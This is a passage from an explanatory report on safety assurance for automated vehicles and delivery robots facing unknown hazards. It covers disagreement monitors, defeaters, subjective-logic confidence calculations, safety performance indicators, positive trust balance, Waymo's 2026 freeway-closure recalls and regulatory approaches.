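| Disagreement with the correction | 2.5 | 11.2 |

These figures assume that the agent avoids the obstacle whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The correction reduces hits by a factor of about 1.6, and the whole monitor reduces them by a factor of 17. The paper's text gives 1.75 and 20, which don't match its table.

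Eilers and colleagues then imagine a safety target of fewer than 3 hits per 1,000. The plain monitor misses it and the corrected one meets it, which they present as an example of improving a system and its argument iteratively. This approach is sensible, but meeting a target chosen after the results are known is weak support for a safety claim.

A more basic problem with the correction is that the monitor must be told which object is unknown before it can replace it with a familiar one. The researchers supplied this information in the experiment. On a street, identifying the unknown object is the hard part, and a robot that could do it would have little need for the rest of the method. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable familiar scene to future work.

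They also describe the monitor as an external observer, which would give the outside view that Burton and Herd call for. But it is external only to the watched agent's software, because it consists of agents trained on the same kinds of obstacle. The plain disagreement monitor still cut hits by a factor of 11 without any information about the obstacle, which is the more useful result for an assurance case.

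### Is machine learning the main difficulty?

Safety engineers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from machine learning and how much from the open world. The answer affects where a team should spend its effort.

Koopman sums up one side of the debate as "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The V is a traditional model of engineering in which a team refines requirements step by step down to the code, then tests each level on the way back up. When done carefully, this gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. A trained network disrupts the process because no particular part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "detect people lying down".

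Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reply in *What's Really Different with AI?* that machine learning is only part of the problem, and that the root cause is the uncertainty of an open world. In their example, a car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out between two of them. The developers never specified that hidden areas can contain people, so the car is going too fast to stop. Hand-written software built to the same specification would make the same mistake.

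After correcting the specification, a team using machine learning must then ensure that the training images include labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues also accept that networks are opaque and that a small change in the input can greatly change the output. Like them, Rueß and Burton separate difficulties of the task from difficulties of the technique, but they warn that the two are closely related.

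The open world seems to explain surprises better than machine learning does. Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road outside crossings, and Waymo's slowed for deep water instead of stopping. Engineers could have made either mistake without using any machine learning.

Koopman's position is stronger when it comes to the evidence a team can collect. Bansal and colleagues calculate the smallest detectable obstacle, but no similar calculation is readily available for a learned detector, so its safety case has to rely more on tests. If the delivery robot used a learned detector for its emergency stop, it would meet no more surprises on the streets than before, but G4 would no longer be supported by a calculation and would rest almost entirely on the 300 trial objects.

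## Challenging the argument and keeping it valid after release

An assurance case can have evidence under every goal and still be wrong. The delivery robot's case depends on eight assumptions, and a skipping rope could show that one of them is false. A reviewer looks for such weaknesses before release, and the team has to keep looking afterwards because streets, software and fleet size change.

### Defeaters

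A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in an assurance case. The argument for the delivery robot is open to all three kinds of attack:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| In a test, the robot drove into a skipping rope | The claim that it stops for 99 per cent of unlisted obstacles | Add a contact bumper, or lower the claim |
| The team chose all 300 trial objects, and they are all bulky | The evidence from the trial | Repeat the trial with objects chosen by outsiders |
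| A dog's lead can catch a wheel from the side | The inference that the six goals are enough | Add a goal for contact from the side |

A team that can't answer a defeater should record it as a residual doubt, along with who accepted it and why.

In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, the people who write the case also search for defeaters. They keep answered defeaters on record so that a later reviewer can check whether each answer still holds. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Nobody can be sure that an argument meets this standard on an open street, but the search is still useful.

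Assurance 2.0 also assesses how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. A robot that can't detect ropes would pass a trial with 300 boxes and toys just as easily as one that can. The trial therefore provides no evidence about rope detection, however many boxes the team adds.

Waymo records counter-arguments in its safety case. This is good practice, but outsiders cannot judge how thorough the counter-arguments are unless they can read them.

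Counting defeaters is a poor way to measure confidence. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe a method that scores a claim by the share of its defeaters that the team has eliminated. They stress that a score of 3/5 does not mean 60 per cent confidence. A team could raise that score to 8/10 by adding five easy defeaters and eliminating them. The score also leaves out any defeater that nobody has thought of.

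### Questions for the reviewer

These questions tend to expose a weak argument about unknowns:

1. Who outside the team has tried to extend the hazard list, and what did they add?
2. Did the team set its rule for stopping the search before the search began?
3. Which test results would have been different if the claim were false?
4. What does the whole vehicle do, as opposed to the detector alone, when it meets an object with no label?
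5. Which objects could every sensor channel miss?
6. Who supplied each figure, and what supports it?
7. What observation after release would make the team withdraw the claim, and who has the power to act on it?

"Nothing" is a bad answer to the first question, because a competent outsider nearly always adds something to a list of street hazards. An unchanged list suggests that nobody looked hard. The sixth question can matter more than any test result.

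### A high score with one unsupported figure

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses a method called subjective logic to judge how far test evidence shows that a requirement is met. Suppose, for example, that a learned component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. A check of 1,000 labels finds three errors, so some of the passes may be failures. The supplier of the test data also gives a figure for how well the data represent real use, but no evidence for it.

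Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, Herd and Burton calculate them as

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

With no evidence, the opinion is all uncertainty. To get a single estimate, the method usually splits the uncertainty evenly between success and failure, which gives *b* + *u*/2.

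If the evidence may be unreliable, the method multiplies *b* and *d* by the belief that the evidence is reliable and adds the remainder to the uncertainty. The label check gives a belief of 997/1,002, or 0.995. A belief of 0.99 in the supplier's figure reproduces the example's adjusted estimate of 98.76 per cent. The lower bound in the table is the bottom of the 95 per cent interval for the true pass rate, calculated from the same three numbers.

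| Evidence taken into account | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.9949 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Tests and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Also the supplier's figure, believed at 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |
| Also the supplier's figure, believed at 0.90 | 0.8910 | 0.0045 | 0.1045 | 94.3% | 81% |

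Suppose the requirement is 98 per cent. The adjusted estimate of 98.76 per cent meets it, but the lower bound of 96.3 per cent does not. The lower bound was still above 98 per cent after the label check, and the supplier's figure brought it below. Even an unlimited number of further tests of the same kind, with the same pass rate, would reduce the uncertainty only from 0.0150 to 0.0149, so the team needs evidence about where the data came from.

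The last row shows how much the lower bound depends on a judgement. Nothing in the example favours 0.99 over 0.90, yet the bound falls by 15 percentage points between them. Herd and Burton acknowledge that more empirical work is needed to establish how well such distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. The calculation is best used to find the weakest piece of evidence, and is less trustworthy as a measurement of the true pass rate.

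Wrong labels may also hide more failures than the method allows for. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that hard-to-label cases are often hard for the model too. A cautious reviewer would therefore assume that every wrong label hides a failure. With 0.3 per cent of labels wrong, the failure rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. Three wrong labels in 1,000 could also come from a true label error rate of nearly 0.8 per cent, which would raise the failure rate to about 1.3 per cent.

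### Doubt that resists a number

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd sort doubts with a scale devised by the economist Sheila Dow. They use its first four levels, which apply to the test example as follows:

- Level 1 is randomness in the world, such as whether the next test passes.
- Level 2 is doubt about an estimated probability. With 40,000 tests, the pass rate is probably between 99.4 and 99.6 per cent.
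- Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, which covers the labels and the supplier's figure.
- Level 4 is doubt about the structure of the situation itself, including which kinds of object the system could meet.

Burton and Herd place unknown unknowns at level 4, where they think reliable numbers are no longer possible. Measuring a probability requires knowing the range of possible outcomes. The supplier may have calculated its figure by checking the recordings against a list of road users. That figure can be 100 per cent even if horse-drawn carriages are missing from both. A reviewer could reduce the belief from 0.99 to 0.95 "for things nobody imagined", but would have no reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.6.

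The Good–Turing estimate relies on assumptions about the log and the world that are themselves level 4 knowledge, which the estimate can't supply, so it isn't a counterexample. It also doesn't indicate how the new thing will affect the car.

Dow's scale allows ranking at level 4. A reviewer can reasonably judge that engineers know a fenced depot better than a city centre during a carnival, without assigning a number to either. This ranking is enough to justify a lower speed or a narrower ODD in the city.

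Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide the argument into two parts. One claims that the system is safe when its assumptions hold, and the other that it copes when they fail. Their example is a motorway driving function that must not miss signs for construction sites. If *A* means that the assumptions hold, the total probability of success is

*P*(success) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(success if *A*) + *P*(not *A*) × *P*(success if not *A*)

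Suppose the function succeeds 98 per cent of the time when the assumptions hold and 50 per cent when they fail. If they hold 99 per cent of the time, its overall success rate is 97.5 per cent. If the function never succeeded when the assumptions failed, the rate would still be 97.0 per cent, so a team might decide that handling those cases is hardly worth the expense. If the assumptions hold only 90 per cent of the time, the two rates are 93.2 and 88.2 per cent. Overconfidence in the assumptions therefore makes protection against surprises look less valuable than it is.

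A surprise can satisfy every written assumption, so Herd and colleagues oversimplify when they equate failed assumptions with unknown scenarios. The assumptions in their example concern the camera and the weather, and a hand-painted construction sign on a clear day violates none of them. The claim about coping should also cover surprises like this.

### Safety performance indicators

After release, a team needs to notice when the safety case stops being true. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs), which Koopman and Wagner describe as operational measurements tied directly to the safety case. Lagging indicators count harm that has occurred, such as injuries, while leading indicators, such as near misses, give a warning before anyone is hurt.

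Each important assumption should have an indicator and a threshold. The delivery robot's forecast is at most about one unlisted obstacle in its path per 1,000 km, or five in 5,000 km. If that is right, the chance of meeting 11 or more in 5,000 km is at most about 1.4 per cent. The team could therefore agree in advance to reopen the case if the robot meets 11, even if it stops safely every time.

An average over all conditions can hide a serious local failure. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7 per cent. If the fleet then missed 30 of 100 cones at night-time road closures, the pooled rate would fall only to 94.6 per cent. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating performance separately for each situation, which would reveal the failure.

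Indicators are weakest against true unknown unknowns, because somebody has to choose what to measure. At least one channel should therefore accept reports of any kind. Comments from remote operators, calls from the police and complaints from residents can all reveal a problem that has no indicator yet.

### Releasing a vehicle under remaining doubt

Many developers aim for a positive risk balance, meaning that the automated car causes less harm than human drivers would. Showing this before release can take an impractical amount of driving. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose a "positive trust balance", in which the developer releases the car when the evidence supports an acceptable expected level of safety, even though the uncertainty still includes unacceptable outcomes. The developer must also do as much testing and analysis as is practicable, use sound engineering, correct problems rapidly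 based on field data, and have a strong safety culture.

In an invented example, human drivers have 0.4 serious crashes per million km on the roads in question. Engineers are 90 per cent sure that their car will have 0.1, but see a 10 per cent chance of a hidden weakness that would raise the rate to 2. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29, which is better than the human rate, but there is still a 10 per cent chance that the car's rate is five times the human rate.

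A pilot fleet could settle most of this doubt. Over 2 million km, a bad car would have four serious crashes on average and only a 2 per cent chance of having none. If the pilot has no serious crash, the probability that the car is bad falls from 10 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. But if the car is bad, the pilot would expose the public to about four serious crashes, compared with 0.8 for human drivers over the same distance.

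Tracking near misses can reveal a bad car after fewer serious crashes. If each serious crash comes with ten near misses, a pilot of 200,000 km without a near miss gives the same confidence as 2 million km without a serious crash. A bad car would cause 0.4 serious crashes on average in the shorter pilot. For this reason, Koopman and Wagner argue for reporting near misses rather than waiting for several fatal crashes before acting.

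Their proposal is open to several objections. Pedestrians share the risk without having agreed to it, and the company that profits from an early release also estimates the expected safety. A promise to fix problems later can become an excuse for releasing a worse car. Koopman and Wagner anticipate this and rule out low initial standards justified by future updates. Their main safeguard is safety culture, which an outside reviewer will find hard to measure.

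The most serious difficulty with unknown unknowns is that near misses with undetected objects may never appear in the data. If surprises also have a heavy tail, correcting them one at a time may hardly reduce the total. Positive trust balance is defensible for a small, slow pilot that its operator can stop quickly. It is much less convincing as a reason to expand to thousands of cars, unless independent reviewers also examine what the indicators do not measure.

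### Waymo's freeway closures

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and amended on 2 July, gives the counts and causes for the spring. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the autumn counts from the later recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
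| 11 April | One incursion into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more in Phoenix |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, which leads to restrictions on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
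| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two new recalls |

In the Phoenix incidents, the cars failed to recognise planned closures and drove past signs closing the ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked off the closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to a failure to recognise the construction zone (a perception fault), to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning fault), or to both. It doesn't say how many incidents were due to each, and it left the form's field for the cause blank.

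The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. For the permanent remedy, Waymo still promised only better software and additional operating procedures in the version it submitted to NHTSA on 17 June. The amended version is more specific. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help.

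Slowing down on suspicion is the most interesting of these changes for unknown unknowns. It may help at a closure that looks unlike any in the training data, provided something about the scene raises suspicion.

Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the software, too soon for field experience to show that the repair worked. The 13 spring incidents fell on three days in a period of 38, or about one day in 13. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 380 days without an incident, at the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95 per cent confidence that such days had become ten times rarer. It might need somewhat fewer, because it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Either way, the decision to resume had to rely on simulation, staged closures or other tests, and Waymo describes none of these in the filing.

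Eleven more incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November, close to the spring's 13 over a similar number of days. The two counts don't show whether the software had improved, because Waymo doesn't give the freeway distance driven in either period and its fleet had grown. An indicator for this hazard would need to count incursions per million freeway kilometres or, preferably, per closure encountered.

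Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two events that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV concluded that earlier corrections had not fixed the problem. By 18 November, Waymo had stopped driverless freeway trips in every market, although California's order applied only within the state.

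The first of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles. According to Rivers, the documents report no collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. In the meantime, it again kept the cars off freeways.

The second concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Perhaps the software dropped the instruction when it could no longer see the officer. That would resemble the lost history in the Tempe crash, but the report doesn't explain the fault in enough detail to be sure. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

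### Why a recurrence is a different problem

By October, a closed freeway lane was no longer an unknown unknown for Waymo, which had described the hazard in a recall report four months earlier. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenario had moved from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous). The remaining uncertainty was about how well the repair worked, and it was epistemic because tests could reduce it.

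Before April, a reviewer would have asked how Waymo searched for hazards, but after June the reviewer should ask how many kinds of closure the company had tested, at what times of day and with which arrangements of cones.

Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances, and some of the later incidents may have been new in an important way. For example, a line of police vehicles slowing traffic has no cones and no fixed position, so a car that handles every construction zone could still misread it.

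This defence weakens the safety case. If the new incidents came from the same weakness as the old ones, the repair failed. If they came from new weaknesses, the repair covered fewer situations than it needed to before Waymo returned to freeways. Either way, at least for closed lanes, it can no longer rely on the claim that the company promptly repairs the cause of each surprise. That claim is one of the main reasons for accepting unknown hazards at release.

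### Who decides that the case no longer holds

Waymo's filing describes how the company made this decision, a process outsiders rarely see. The Field Safety Committee met the day after the May incidents and restricted freeway driving. The Safety Board reviewed the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. Dividing the work this way is sensible because a restriction should take hours, while a diagnosis may take weeks.

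The process was slower in April. The first Phoenix incident happened on 11 April, and the review started on 20 April, the day after five more incidents. The filing records no action between those dates and does not give the date the committee learned of the first incident. In November, the state imposed the restriction in California.

Burton and Herd recommend that when new evidence contradicts an argument, the operator should withdraw the system or restrict its use until someone has built a new argument that accounts for the evidence. Before release, a team can adopt a rule that any event that falsifies a written assumption suspends every claim that depends on that assumption, whether or not anyone was hurt. The restriction then applies automatically, and anyone who wants to lift it must justify doing so.

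The person who applies the rule should have the authority to stop the service without asking those responsible for its growth. Each restriction should also match the claim that failed, for example by closing one street for a rolled-up carpet, or all freeways for repeated incursions at speed. If every unfamiliar object closed a whole city, staff would soon stop reporting them.

### What regulators require

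Authorities differ mainly in whether they examine the safety argument before release or act on problems afterwards.

US federal law has traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, without advance approval of a safety case. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must report it within five working days. Waymo met this deadline by reporting on 12 June, four days after the Safety Board's decision (NHTSA, 2026). States can add their own conditions, as California did through Waymo's deployment permit.

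The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles before use and continuing to regulate them afterwards. It sets the level of safety by reference to careful and competent human drivers and leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and safety management system, and the vehicle must pass tests. The manufacturer must then monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has similar requirements. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader automated driving regulation built around a safety case.

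These frameworks require an acceptable level of risk, not a complete list of hazards. California's conditions for reopening its freeways to Waymo raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. Waymo can stage closures and emergency vehicles on a test track. But there is no complete list of "other roadway hazards" to test against, so the company will have to show how it searched for them and how its cars respond to those it missed.
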